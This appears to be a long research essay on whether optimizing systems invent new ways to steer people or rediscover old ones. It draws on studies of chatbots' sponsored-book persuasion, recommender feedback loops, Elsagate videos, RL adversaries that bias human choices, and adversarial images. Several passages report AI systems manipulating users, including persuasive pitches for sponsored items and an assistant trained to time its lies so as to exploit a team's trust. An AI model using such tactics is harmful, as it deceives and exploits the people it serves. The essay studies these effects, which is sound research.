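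Chatbots already use sales techniques that booksellers would recognize. In the main persuasion condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They tailored the pitch to the customer 65 points more often and appealed to a book's popularity 33 points more often. Fabrication rose by only 3 points. If a model trained to increase sales then used the same techniques, the training would not be needed to explain where it got them.

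A model may also remember which techniques worked. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) had commercial models compare pairs of headlines, with instructions that named Upworthy and the years 2014–2015. The paper acknowledges that a model could answer from remembered test results instead of judging the headlines, and that it didn't try instructions without those details. A model that seems to have worked out what makes people click may therefore be repeating what Upworthy's tests found a decade earlier.

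Most of the "unoptimized" models in these experiments had already been trained on human preferences, and that training may have produced some of their baseline habits. Comparing these models with one trained only to predict text would show how much the earlier training contributed.

A simple check for recall is to ask the original model for the tactic. If it can produce good examples from a short description, it probably had the tactic already. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that it lacked the tactic, because safety training may make it refuse.

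A more demanding check would remove the knowledge from the model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes this for scientific discoveries but does not test it. Researchers would choose a known result, such as a theorem, and make a model forget it along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and indirect chains of reasoning. They would then ask the model to derive the theorem from basic axioms and have software check the proof. A model that succeeded would have worked the theorem out rather than remembered it.

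With persuasion, it is much harder to specify what knowledge to remove from the model. To remove flattery, researchers would have to remove advice about flattery, most novels, many job application letters and much ordinary politeness. The removal may also be superficial. Yang notes that a little further training can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Optimizing for persuasion is itself further training, so if flattery returned, the training might only have restored what the model had learned before. As a control, researchers could take another copy of the model after the removal and train it for just as long on something unrelated, such as arithmetic. If flattery returned only in the copy trained to persuade, rediscovery would be more plausible, though persuasion training might still be better than arithmetic at restoring old knowledge about people.

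Training a model from scratch without persuasive text would avoid that problem. If researchers trained one on technical manuals and weather reports, then optimized it on ratings from real people, and it began to flatter them, that would be a rediscovery much like AlphaZero's of the value of chess pieces. It would show that optimization can find a human weakness that the training text doesn't describe. If the model never learned to flatter, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned too little about people to hold a conversation. If it found a tactic that nobody recognized, researchers would still have to look for a precedent.

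A more practical design would select training text by date instead of subject. Researchers could train a model only on text published before 1900, which contains plenty of persuasion, and optimize it on people today. They could then look for tactics whose earliest known descriptions date from 1900 or later. The main risks are that later text, such as a modern preface to an old book, could get into the training data, and that researchers would miss earlier uses of these tactics.

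## Who found a technique when platforms, creators and audiences adapt to each other?

On a video platform, creators change their work in response to what the ranking system promotes, viewers' habits change with what they see, and the platform retrains its ranking model on the result. Researchers can't change the reward and keep everything else the same, as they can in a laboratory, so it can be hard to say who found a technique even when everyone agrees that it spread.

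### How the loop works

Suppose a cook edits a video in a hurry, and the finished dish appears for half a second at the start and not again until the end. More viewers than usual watch to the end. The ranking model, which predicts watch time, learns from those viewings and recommends the video more widely. Other cooks see the view count and copy the edit, and some of them explain in forums that the algorithm favors a flash of the dish. After a few months, viewers expect the flash and skip videos that lack it. When the platform retrains its model on the new data, the model's scores for videos with the flash rise again because those videos hold viewers better, partly because the most skilled cooks now use the flash and partly because viewers expect it.

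The cook made the first example by accident, the ranking system selected it, the copiers turned it into a style, and the viewers put creators who left it out at a disadvantage. Seaver takes a similar idea from the anthropology of animal traps. A trap is built on what the hunter has learned about an animal's habits, but it works only if the animal acts on those habits.

Creators' theories about the algorithm can be wrong and still change it. If successful creators believe that yellow titles help, yellow titles will appear mostly on videos that hold viewers for other reasons. A model trained on those videos may learn to favor yellow titles, which would make the theory true. Someone who later examined the platform might wrongly conclude that the software had discovered something about human vision.

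### Creators as optimizers

A creator who tries variants, watches the likes and repeats what does well is doing by hand what a bandit algorithm does with far more data. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether ordinary Twitter users learn this way. They built a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. A doubling of the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted 2–3% more outrage on that user's next day of tweeting. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

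These results are only correlations, and people who express more outrage may also choose to follow more extreme accounts. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. In the first, participants chose between an outraged and a neutral political tweet in each of 30 rounds. The outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those. People who had first scrolled through a feed full of outrage mostly picked the outraged tweet in the first round, before they had received any likes, so they were also copying what seemed normal.

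The participants chose between tweets that other people had written, so the experiments show how people select a style, not how they invent one. On a real platform, the ranking software also affects how many likes a post can get by controlling how many people see it. As a result, creators can learn from their likes to express outrage, even if nobody at the company wants them to.

Creators also find weaknesses in the software, which are easy to mistake for weaknesses in people. Ribes (2020) describes the "Reply Girls" in *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* In 2011, YouTube displayed video replies prominently beside the popular videos they answered. A few users began posting about five short replies a day, always to very popular videos, with sexualized preview images. Many viewers disliked the replies, complained in the comments and left early, but the software counted the visits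 and complaints in the replies' favor.

Only the preview images count as an attention exploit, because such an exploit has to work through a human weakness. They influenced people with one of the oldest tactics in advertising. Attaching a reply to a popular video took advantage of YouTube's software, and would have achieved little on a site that listed videos by date.

### Why tricks and quality can rise together

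Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model competition between creators as a game. Each creator chooses how much quality and how much trickery to put into one item. Both increase engagement. Trickery does so at a lower production cost, but it makes the item less enjoyable, while quality makes it more enjoyable. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item that the viewer would be willing to watch. Creators gain when their items are shown, and they pay production costs whether or not their items are shown.

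A simplified version shows how the main results arise. Let q be the amount of quality and g the amount of trickery, with

enjoyment = 1 + q − g

engagement = q + g

Suppose a viewer leaves if enjoyment falls below zero. Each unit of quality takes one unit of effort, trickery takes none, and competition drives a creator to put in 5 units of effort. The creator produces 5 units of quality and adds 6 of trickery, the most the viewer will tolerate. Viewers tolerate more trickery in a better item, so quality and trickery rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for their general model and find the same positive correlation in a set of tweets.

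If trickery costs 0.5 per unit, the same budget buys only 3 units of quality and 4 of trickery. Raising the cost of trickery can therefore lower quality, because creators still need trickery to compete and have less left to spend on quality. Engagement ranking can also leave viewers worse off than random recommendations. When recommendations are random, extra effort gains the creator nothing, so q and g are both zero and the viewer's enjoyment is 1, compared with 0 under engagement ranking.

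In this model, the ranking rule gives creators an incentive to use as much trickery as viewers will tolerate, and they do. But the model treats trickery as a quantity, so it can explain why creators use more of it but not how one of them thinks of a new trick.

A different model, from *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), shows how new genres can appear without any new insight into people. Each item is a list of numbers, and each user sees the item that best matches the user's own list. The cost of producing an item is the overall size of its numbers raised to a power β. If two users have entirely different tastes, an item that pleases both as much as a specialized item pleases one has to be √2 times as large, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much and reaches twice the audience. Making such an item is worthwhile only if β is at most 2. Above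 2, creators specialize and spread out over infinitely many genres. A change in how steeply production costs rise could therefore fill a platform with odd niche genres even if the ranking rule and the viewers stayed the same.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose researchers could run a whole video platform four times: once with algorithmic ranking, once with creators who test variants, once with both, and once with neither. In each run, they measure the share of watched videos that open with a brief clip of the ending. The numbers here are invented.

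| | Creators test variants | Creators don't test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic ranking | 40% | 12% |
| No algorithmic ranking | 10% | 8% |

Ranking alone adds 4 percentage points to the 8% that would use the style anyway, and testing alone adds 2. If the two simply added up, the platform with both would reach 14%. It reaches 40%, and the other 26 points come from their interaction:

share = 8 + 4R + 2T + 26RT

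R is 1 if the platform uses ranking and 0 otherwise, and T is defined the same way for testing. Ranking has little to promote unless someone supplies good variants, and a creator's improvements reach few people unless something promotes them.

Those 26 points can't be divided between ranking and testing in a unique way. If ranking came first, it seems to have added 4 points and testing 28. If testing came first, it seems to have added 2 points and ranking 30. Averaging the two orders gives ranking 17 points and testing 15, but averaging is a convention and adds no information about what happened.

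Some questions do have definite answers, such as what would happen if the platform dropped ranking. A regulator can expect the style's share to fall by 30 points. If creators stopped testing instead, it would fall by 28. These falls add up to 58 points, although ranking and testing together added only 32. The sum is larger because removing either one also removes their interaction, so both figures include it. A company and a critic could both be right if the company said that ranking alone adds only 4 points and the critic said that most of the style would disappear without it.

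The size of an effect also doesn't show who found the technique. With neither ranking nor testing, 8% of the videos watched already use the flash, so the two together only amplified it. If the flash appeared only in the version with both, and reached 40% there, it would depend on both, and neither could be credited with finding it alone. Adding viewers' habits as a third factor would require eight versions of the platform, four of them with those habits switched off, which nobody can do.

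### The strange children's videos of 2017

In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to large numbers of YouTube videos that looked made for small children but were bizarre, violent or sexual. Many used familiar characters without permission, including Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, and the controversy became known as Elsagate. The videos seemed a good candidate for a technique that nobody had designed.

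Bridle (2017), in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, describes how video makers combined whatever was already popular. They filled titles with the names of characters, nursery rhymes and toys so that the videos would turn up in searches and recommendations. Common ingredients included the "Finger Family" song, of which Bridle counted at least 17 million versions, and "Wrong Heads", in which characters' heads float over the wrong bodies. In one video, heads from Disney's *Aladdin* swap places while a girl from a different film cries at each mismatch and cheers at each match. In a much nastier video, a dentist tortures the cartoon character Peppa Pig, who then turns into a series of robots and performs a dance about colors.

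Bridle found that the makers included professional actors performing scenes that matched lists of search terms, channels that seemed to assemble stock animations automatically, and people making deliberately offensive parodies. Reporters traced one channel to a business in Vietnam, where a man said a team of about 100 people was producing the videos. Bridle concluded that outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work was automated or where the videos' elements had come from.

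In *YouTube Children's Videos*, Paolillo, Harper and colleagues describe videos that were almost identical except for the characters, such as a lesson about colors with Spider-Man in one version and cockroaches in another. They suggest that the makers were A/B testing on the public. That is plausible, but someone who wanted to appear in as many searches as possible would also make one version for each character. The makers' records could show which explanation is right, since a tester would have compared the results and dropped the versions that did worse.

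Sources also disagree about the makers' motives. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) claims that the videos are a way to get children used to sexual and disturbing content so that pedophiles can groom them more easily. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) describe the uploaders as unscrupulous and potentially driven by profit. Advertising income would be enough to explain most of the videos, but some makers may have had worse motives.

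To see how easily a child might reach inappropriate videos, Papadamou and colleagues wrote a program that searched for something suitable, such as Peppa Pig, and then clicked on recommendations at random. It had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks. That is far too high for a service that toddlers use, but it doesn't show that the recommendation algorithm favored those videos. If the risk was the same at each click, it was about 0.36% per click, which is no higher than the share of inappropriate videos among the ordinary children's videos that the researchers collected, about 0.5%. Both figures are approximate, because a classifier with 84.3% accuracy labeled the videos and the researchers had collected most of them by following recommendations.

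Many of the ingredients have precedents. Picture books with split pages let children put one character's head on another's body long before YouTube. Frightening stories for children are older still. In *Struwwelpeter*, a German picture book from 1845, a tailor cuts off the thumbs of a boy who sucks them. Stuffing a title with search terms is recent, but it mainly influences the software.

A tortured cartoon pig who becomes a dancing robot may well be an unprecedented combination, but nobody has shown that it holds children's attention better than its parts do. The slide-projector test that *Sesame Street* used could have shown whether it does. View counts are not enough to settle this, because bots inflated some of them and a toddler may watch whatever plays next. The "Wrong Heads" video that Bridle describes came from a channel with only 170 subscribers and very few views. Although the video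 had ranked high in a search, it is better evidence of what makers were trying than of what worked.

Many people, some with automated tools, probably recombined popular elements faster than anyone checked the results. To show that the ranking system had found a new weakness in children, someone would need YouTube's records of how often the system offered each version and how children responded.

### What outside evidence can separate

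Ranking experiments can isolate the software's effect on what one person sees today. Milli and colleagues used a chronological feed for comparison, which controls for the accounts each person follows. Without that control, researchers could attribute emotional posts to the ranking when people see them simply because they follow emotional people. Many researchers made a similar mistake when they suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

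However, the ranking system also influences the chronological feed. The people who wrote those tweets had spent years learning what the ranking rewarded, and users tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them. In the invented example, suppose a few users switch to a chronological feed while creators keep making videos for everyone else's ranked feed. Those users might see the flash in 25% of their videos instead of 40%. The experiment would measure a difference of 15 points, although dropping ranking for everybody would eventually lower the share by 30 points.

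The same problem affects an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues discuss. It changed how the feeds ranked posts and found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards their political opponents, even after three months. That is good evidence about the effect of changing some people's feeds, but it doesn't show what would happen if creators also changed what they posted.

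Audits with automated accounts hold the audience's behavior fixed. A researcher can set up two identical accounts, have one watch every sad video to the end, and compare their recommendations. This shows how the software responds to a habit, but not whether real people have the habit or how they acquired it. The random clicks in the toddler audit had the same limitation, since a real toddler is drawn to some pictures more than others.

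Policy changes affect every creator at once, so studying them can show the adaptation that ranking experiments miss. In 2012, YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, partly to get rid of the Reply Girls. Ribes examined 3,376 videos from 25 animation channels to see how animators responded. Three of the channels published 28 videos in 2011, about nine each, and seven published 229 in 2012, about 33 each. Ribes argues that the change pushed animators towards formats that are quicker to produce, such as films made inside video games.

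The timing fits, but the evidence is weak. Ribes chose the channels from a 2019 list of leading animation channels, so the sample leaves out animators who failed to adapt and gave up. The figure for 2011 comes from only three channels, and nothing shows what the animators would have done if YouTube had kept its old rules. A comparison with animators on another site during the same months would help, though many of those animators were moving to YouTube.

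Removing content can also distort the record. After the outcry in late 2017, YouTube deleted many of the disturbing children's videos. Paolillo and colleagues studied videos published from 2016 to 2018 and concluded that the platform now seemed to police such content effectively. But they collected the channels' catalogs in January 2019, so their sample would lack most of what YouTube had already deleted. This makes it weaker evidence of what children saw in 2017 than of what remained on the platform.

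A platform could run a much better test by changing the ranking in some language communities and not in others, then waiting long enough for creators to adapt. If it also withheld its preview-image testing tools from half of each group, it would come close to the four versions in the invented example. The groups wouldn't be perfectly separate, because creators could still test by hand and some post in several languages.

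Even without an experiment, platform logs would help show who found a technique. They would show how many times the software offered a video, which a public view count doesn't. A million views could come from two million offers, suggesting a very attractive video, or from fifty million, suggesting heavy promotion. Logs would also show whether promotion or copying came first. If the software promoted the first few videos in a style before anyone copied them, the ranking helped to select that style. If hundreds of creators had adopted the style before the software promoted it, they probably learned it from one another.

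Outsiders usually have much less than this. Papadamou and colleagues found that YouTube gives researchers no interface for retrieving videos from YouTube Kids, and Paolillo and colleagues note that YouTube does not publicly define what it counts as a children's video. Even complete logs would not record why a creator first tried something, so the cook's hurried edit would look the same as a deliberate one.

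### Better prediction or exploitation?

Even if someone proved that a ranking system had increased clicks, the clicks alone wouldn't show why. A woman who runs marathons may click more because the system has learned that she enjoys running videos, or because it has learned that she will watch almost anything after midnight.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) proposes a way to tell these apart. Researchers first estimate what users prefer, then let the recommendation software learn from those users, and then check whether the additional clicks go to things they already favored. Suppose the old software gets the runner to click on ten videos a week, eight of them about subjects she already liked. The new software gets 15 clicks, but still only eight are about those subjects, so all five additional clicks go to other subjects. When the researchers tested several recommendation algorithms,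 those with high click rates hadn't necessarily captured users' initial preferences better. Some of the gain came from prompting people to choose items they had not favored at first.

But people also discover new interests. If the runner's seven other clicks were on jazz, and she now goes to concerts, she has benefited from the software. A measure based on her initial preferences would count that as manipulation unless somebody asked her about it later.

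Users surveyed by Milli and colleagues said they liked the political tweets in their ranked feed less than those in their chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06).

Stated preferences don't always separate wants from weaknesses either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a different result. If the result held, it would mean that many people want to read attacks on their opponents even when they stop to think about it, and that a system supplying those attacks is both predicting a preference and appealing to a bias.

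## Have optimizers found unfamiliar ways to steer people in the laboratory?

Researchers can see what an optimizer found much more clearly in a laboratory, where there are no creators copying one another and no audience that has spent years adapting to the software. They can also build an optimizer that has never read any human writing, so it cannot be recalling a technique from something it read. The best evidence of this kind comes from simple computer games played for a few cents and from photographs with slightly altered pixels.

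### An adversary trained on simulated people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built software to steer people's choices. They first recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and outcomes so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, with this network as a surrogate for people, because training on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary played against the surrogate repeatedly and scored points whenever the surrogate did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

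In the reward task, a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face after a choice means the person earned a cent, and a sad face means they earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary sets whether each square will pay. Its aim is to get the person to choose one side, say the left, as often as possible. But it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game, so it can't pay for every left choice and never for a right one.

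The surrogate was trained on data from 484 people, and the adversary was then tested on 157 others. These 157 people chose the target side 70% of the time, although both sides offered the same number of rewards (p < 0.001 compared with an even split). The surrogate chose it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was less effective against people.

During each game, the surrogate followed the person's choices, which gave the adversary a running estimate of what the person would do next. Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games to see how the adversary used this estimate. It typically began by rewarding the target side many times in a row. Once the player was choosing that side consistently, the adversary rewarded it only now and then, which saved rewards for later while the player mostly stayed with that side. If the player strayed, a short burst of rewards brought them back. Meanwhile,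 the adversary used up the other side's 25 rewards by assigning them when the player was about to choose the target side, so the player rarely saw them.

Against players who tended to alternate, the adversary timed its rewards more precisely. If the target was the left square, for example, a player who tried the right square and got nothing would usually go back to the left on the next turn. The adversary therefore put a reward on the right square for that turn, when the player was unlikely to find it.

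The response task tests self-control. Over 350 trials, people press the space bar whenever they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who got its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order. The adversary moved rare symbols towards the end, when people were already making more errors, but kept them far enough apart that people did not become alert again.

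In the trust game, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decides how much to invest with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner returns any share of it, from none to all. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the partner and earn as much as it could, then tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them.

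They trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, and tested it on 155 people. If a person invested 10 of their 20 units, for example, the adversary returned about a third of the resulting 30, so each side ended the round with 20. Each adversary did better at the goal it was trained for than a partner that repaid at random. The method can therefore steer people towards a fair or an unfair result, depending on the goal set in training.

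### Old tactics found without human help

Most of these tactics are old. Confidence tricksters have long won people's trust with small honest dealings before taking their money. Slot machines use partial reinforcement, rewarding a behavior only some of the time, which B. F. Skinner was studying in animals by the 1930s. Norman Mackworth's experiments for the British air force in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time goes on, the same weakness the adversary used in the response task.

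But the adversary had no text from which to copy these exploits, and its only information about human behavior came from a surrogate with at most ten internal units. The exploits are rediscoveries, like AlphaZero's values for the chess pieces, and they show that search can find a working exploit from records of ordinary behavior alone.

The games did make some of the discoveries easy, however. An adversary that can choose only how much to repay has few ways to make money, and being generous first and stingy later is the obvious one. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues' *Learning to Lie* (2025) left even less to discover. Teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the next 15, software used a model of how the team's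 trust would change to decide when the assistant should lie, and the teams' scores suffered. The software worked out only when to lie, because the researchers had already arranged the honest opening and decided that the assistant would lie by backing the wrong answer of whichever teammate had been most accurate so far.

Placing rewards where the player won't look is a more interesting candidate. It doesn't appear on the usual lists of persuasion tactics, probably because persuaders seldom need it. A shop, for example, has no legal duty to offer equal discounts on the product it wants customers to ignore. People who do face such a duty have thought of something similar. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), a council meets its obligation to display a demolition plan by putting it in a locked filing cabinet in a disused lavatory. The shell game is closer still, since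 the operator makes sure the pea is never under the shell the player picks.

These precedents cover the general tactic of making an offer that nobody will find, but not the narrower one of predicting that a person who has just tried one side and found nothing will avoid it next time, then hiding the reward there for exactly one turn. The narrower tactic would be a stronger candidate for a new exploit if people given the same problem failed to think of it, but two doctoral students entered something very close to it in a competition.

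Dezfouli and colleagues write that the tendencies their adversaries exploit can be seen as "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases", but leave the exact relationship to future research. The adversaries may therefore also exploit weaknesses that nobody has named. One check suggests that the adversary trained on people had at least learned something specific to them. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard model that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. It drew about 73% of the Q-learning model's choices to the target side, but only 58% of the choices of the surrogate trained on people. The adversary trained on people did about as badly against Q-learning, at 55%.

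In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined which parts of the choice process the adversaries change. They fitted networks with only four internal units, few enough to inspect, and found each network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference a network settles on if the same event keeps repeating, such as choosing one square and getting no reward. In the reward task, only the fixed points for unrewarded choices shifted significantly. One moved from −0.24 to +1.11, which, if these are log-odds, raised the probability of choosing a given side from 44% to 75%. The fixed points for rewarded choices showed no clear change (p = 0.396).

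The adversary seems to have worked mainly by changing how people reacted to getting no reward. This would fit what psychologists have long known about partial reinforcement, which makes people and animals persist when the rewards stop. In the response task, people's processing of the common and rare symbols changed in different ways.

George and colleagues also found that a person's fixed points under ordinary conditions predicted how far the adversary would shift them (r = −0.60), and they propose using this to identify people at risk. Some of that correlation may come from measurement error. If a person's starting point looks unusually low partly because of such error, the next measurement will tend to be higher even without manipulation.

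### Mathematical models against psychological intuition

The reward task came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They invited researchers to submit ways of allocating the rewards, under the same rule of 25 for each side, and asked whether mathematical models of learning would steer people better than general psychological principles.

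A designer might reason that first impressions last, and put the target side's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end. With a model of how people learn, the designer can instead have software search the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules for the one that works best on a simulated person, though that simulated person may be unlike real ones. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule optimized for a Q-learning player drew 64% of that player's choices to the target side. The first-impressions schedule drew 55%, and a schedule optimized for a different learning model, CATIE, drew only 53%.

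With real people, the best schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone, according to *Beyond intuition*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the results. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that using a quantitative model was the most successful approach. Ori Plonsky had designed CATIE with Ido Erev.

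However, this conclusion can hold only for the competition's static track, where entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, a program could allocate each reward after seeing the person's earlier choices, and the winner, RaCaS, started from a psychological principle. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their program drew 69.8% of choices to the target side, more than any other entry in either track. The competition tested 3,521 people, 262 of them with RaCaS. RaCaS beat the leading static schedule by about five percentage points, so that schedule drew roughly 65% of choices to the target side.

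Even in the static track, the model had only a small advantage over the best schedule designed by intuition. In *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss recalls that this schedule, the team's best static entry, drew about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. The press release could still be right that the winner beat the intuitive schedules as a group.

The winning static schedule looks like better tuning. It was optimized for CATIE ("Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration"), a model that combines tendencies psychologists had already described, such as repeating one's last choice. The optimization determined which of the 100 trials should carry the rewards, much as the chemists searched for the best temperature, and it gained about one percentage point over the students' guess.

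RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", did have a distinctive tactic of making rewards on the target side predictable. At first, it rewarded every second choice of that side, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the gaps shortened again. If the person tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they came back. The idea came from watching colleagues play earlier versions and keep saying that they had figured out the logic.

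This tactic fails the test of intent because two people thought of it, and it isn't new. A café's loyalty card also gives a reward after a fixed number of purchases, and language-learning apps punish a missed day by ending the user's streak. Animal trainers commonly reward every response at first and then fewer and fewer. It is also uncertain whether regularity drew people in, because RaCaS also rewarded the target side early and hid the other side's rewards. Separating these effects would take a version that did both but gave rewards at irregular intervals.

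RaCaS hid rewards in much the same way as the best candidate from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem assumed that people rarely switch right after winning, a principle they called "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", and used it to hide the other side's rewards in their static schedules. RaCaS then assigned such rewards when it estimated that the person was committed to the target side. The competition's original deadline was in October 2019, a year before Dezfouli and colleagues published, so people facing the same puzzle found much the same tactic by reasoning. RaCaS also steered people about as well as the trained adversary did (69.8% and 70%, respectively), although no experiment has compared the two directly. In the patent examiners' terms, the tactic was obvious, though it may have been unprecedented in this form.

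The steering cost people little money. Those who played against RaCaS earned about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. The players who divided their choices most evenly averaged 28, and the others averaged 24.6. Each reward was worth one cent, so the difference was about three cents. People may stick to a pattern less when more money is at stake.

### Pictures altered by computation

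Image recognition offers a quite different kind of candidate. Software that recognizes objects can mistake a panda for a gibbon after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. To find such a change, a program works out for every pixel whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the network's score for the wrong label. It then shifts all the pixels accordingly, usually many times over. In symbols, it looks for the altered picture x′ that minimizes

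−log P(wrong label | x′)

while no color value differs from the original by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255. If ε is 2, a value of 100 can become anything from 98 to 102. The network again serves as a surrogate, this time for human vision.

Researchers generally believed that such changes did not affect people until Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They modified ten networks to work a little more like the eye, which blurs whatever is away from the center, and then computed changes that fooled all ten at once. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns. The volunteers then had a little over two seconds to say whether they had seen, for example, a cat or a dog.

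At ε = 32, a change large enough to notice, people made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The added clutter alone could have caused this, so Elsayed and colleagues also turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern adds as much clutter but no longer lines up with the picture, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the upright one. The evidence was strong for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001), and weaker for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

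In another condition, neither answer was right. Someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an airplane altered (ε = 40) so that the networks would call it a dog. People chose the intended label more often than chance would predict, so the changes were steering their answers and not merely confusing them. Without a time limit, however, people generally identified what the pictures showed.

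Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelet, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck.

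Across all four sizes of change, people picked the version that the networks favored about 56% of the time. Even at ε = 2 they did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair of pictures, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper image. They were much less sensitive to the changes than a network that wasn't used to compute them, which picked the expected version 85.3% of the time.

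Researchers have disagreed about whether people and networks see the same thing in pictures designed to fool the networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often tell which label a network will give such a picture. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guessing. If a meaningless picture is mostly orange and the possible labels are "basketball" and "submarine", anyone can guess which one the network would choose. When they controlled for such clues, agreement fell to near chance.

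That objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, because both versions of the picture showed the same thing in almost the same colors. The effect was small, at two percentage points in about 390 people, so a few odd pictures could have produced it. The researchers looked for outliers and found no sign of this.

Other networks have produced stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks given extra training to resist altered pictures. Changes that do fool such a network often look meaningful to people too. Gaziv and colleagues found small changes that strongly disrupted people's judgments of what a picture showed, or moved those judgments to a chosen category. They limited the total change across the picture instead of the change to each color value, so the sizes of these changes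 aren't directly comparable with an ε of 2 or 32.

A strong effect could mean that the picture has fooled people or that it has really become a picture of something else. If software turns a cat into a recognizable dog, people who call it a dog aren't making a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports, from informal observation and not an experiment, that some changes of ε = 8 that fooled a robust system also altered what people saw. It therefore disputes engineers' common assumption that a change of that size can never turn a picture into something else.

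Software can also generate pictures that people disagree about. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures generated on the border between two of a network's categories, in the hope that different people would see different things in them. After fitting the networks to a limited number of each person's judgments, the researchers could predict some of these differences. A picture that looks like one thing to most people and another to a chosen few would be useful for targeting, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment treated susceptible users differently.

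All these methods depend on how closely the network resembles human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this resemblance in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using four of the most robust networks, they generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, so that one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's answers about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority choice of other people matched those answers about 86% of the time.

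The 50% average was inevitable, since two networks that disagree can't both be right. The experiment did show that people didn't side with any of the four networks more than with the others. A fairer measure comes from 17 networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A search that pushes a network to extremes can therefore produce pictures that strongly affect the network but tell us little about people, just as AdLlama's surrogate kept giving higher scores to text that had become repetitive.

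### Could a human persuader have done the same?

In broad terms, the altered pictures have precedents. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later backed away from the claim, but the idea of influencing people through something they don't consciously see was known from then on. Painters and camouflage designers had also learned to make one thing resemble another by changing its edges and textures. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their program did this too, for example by breaking up the outline of an object.

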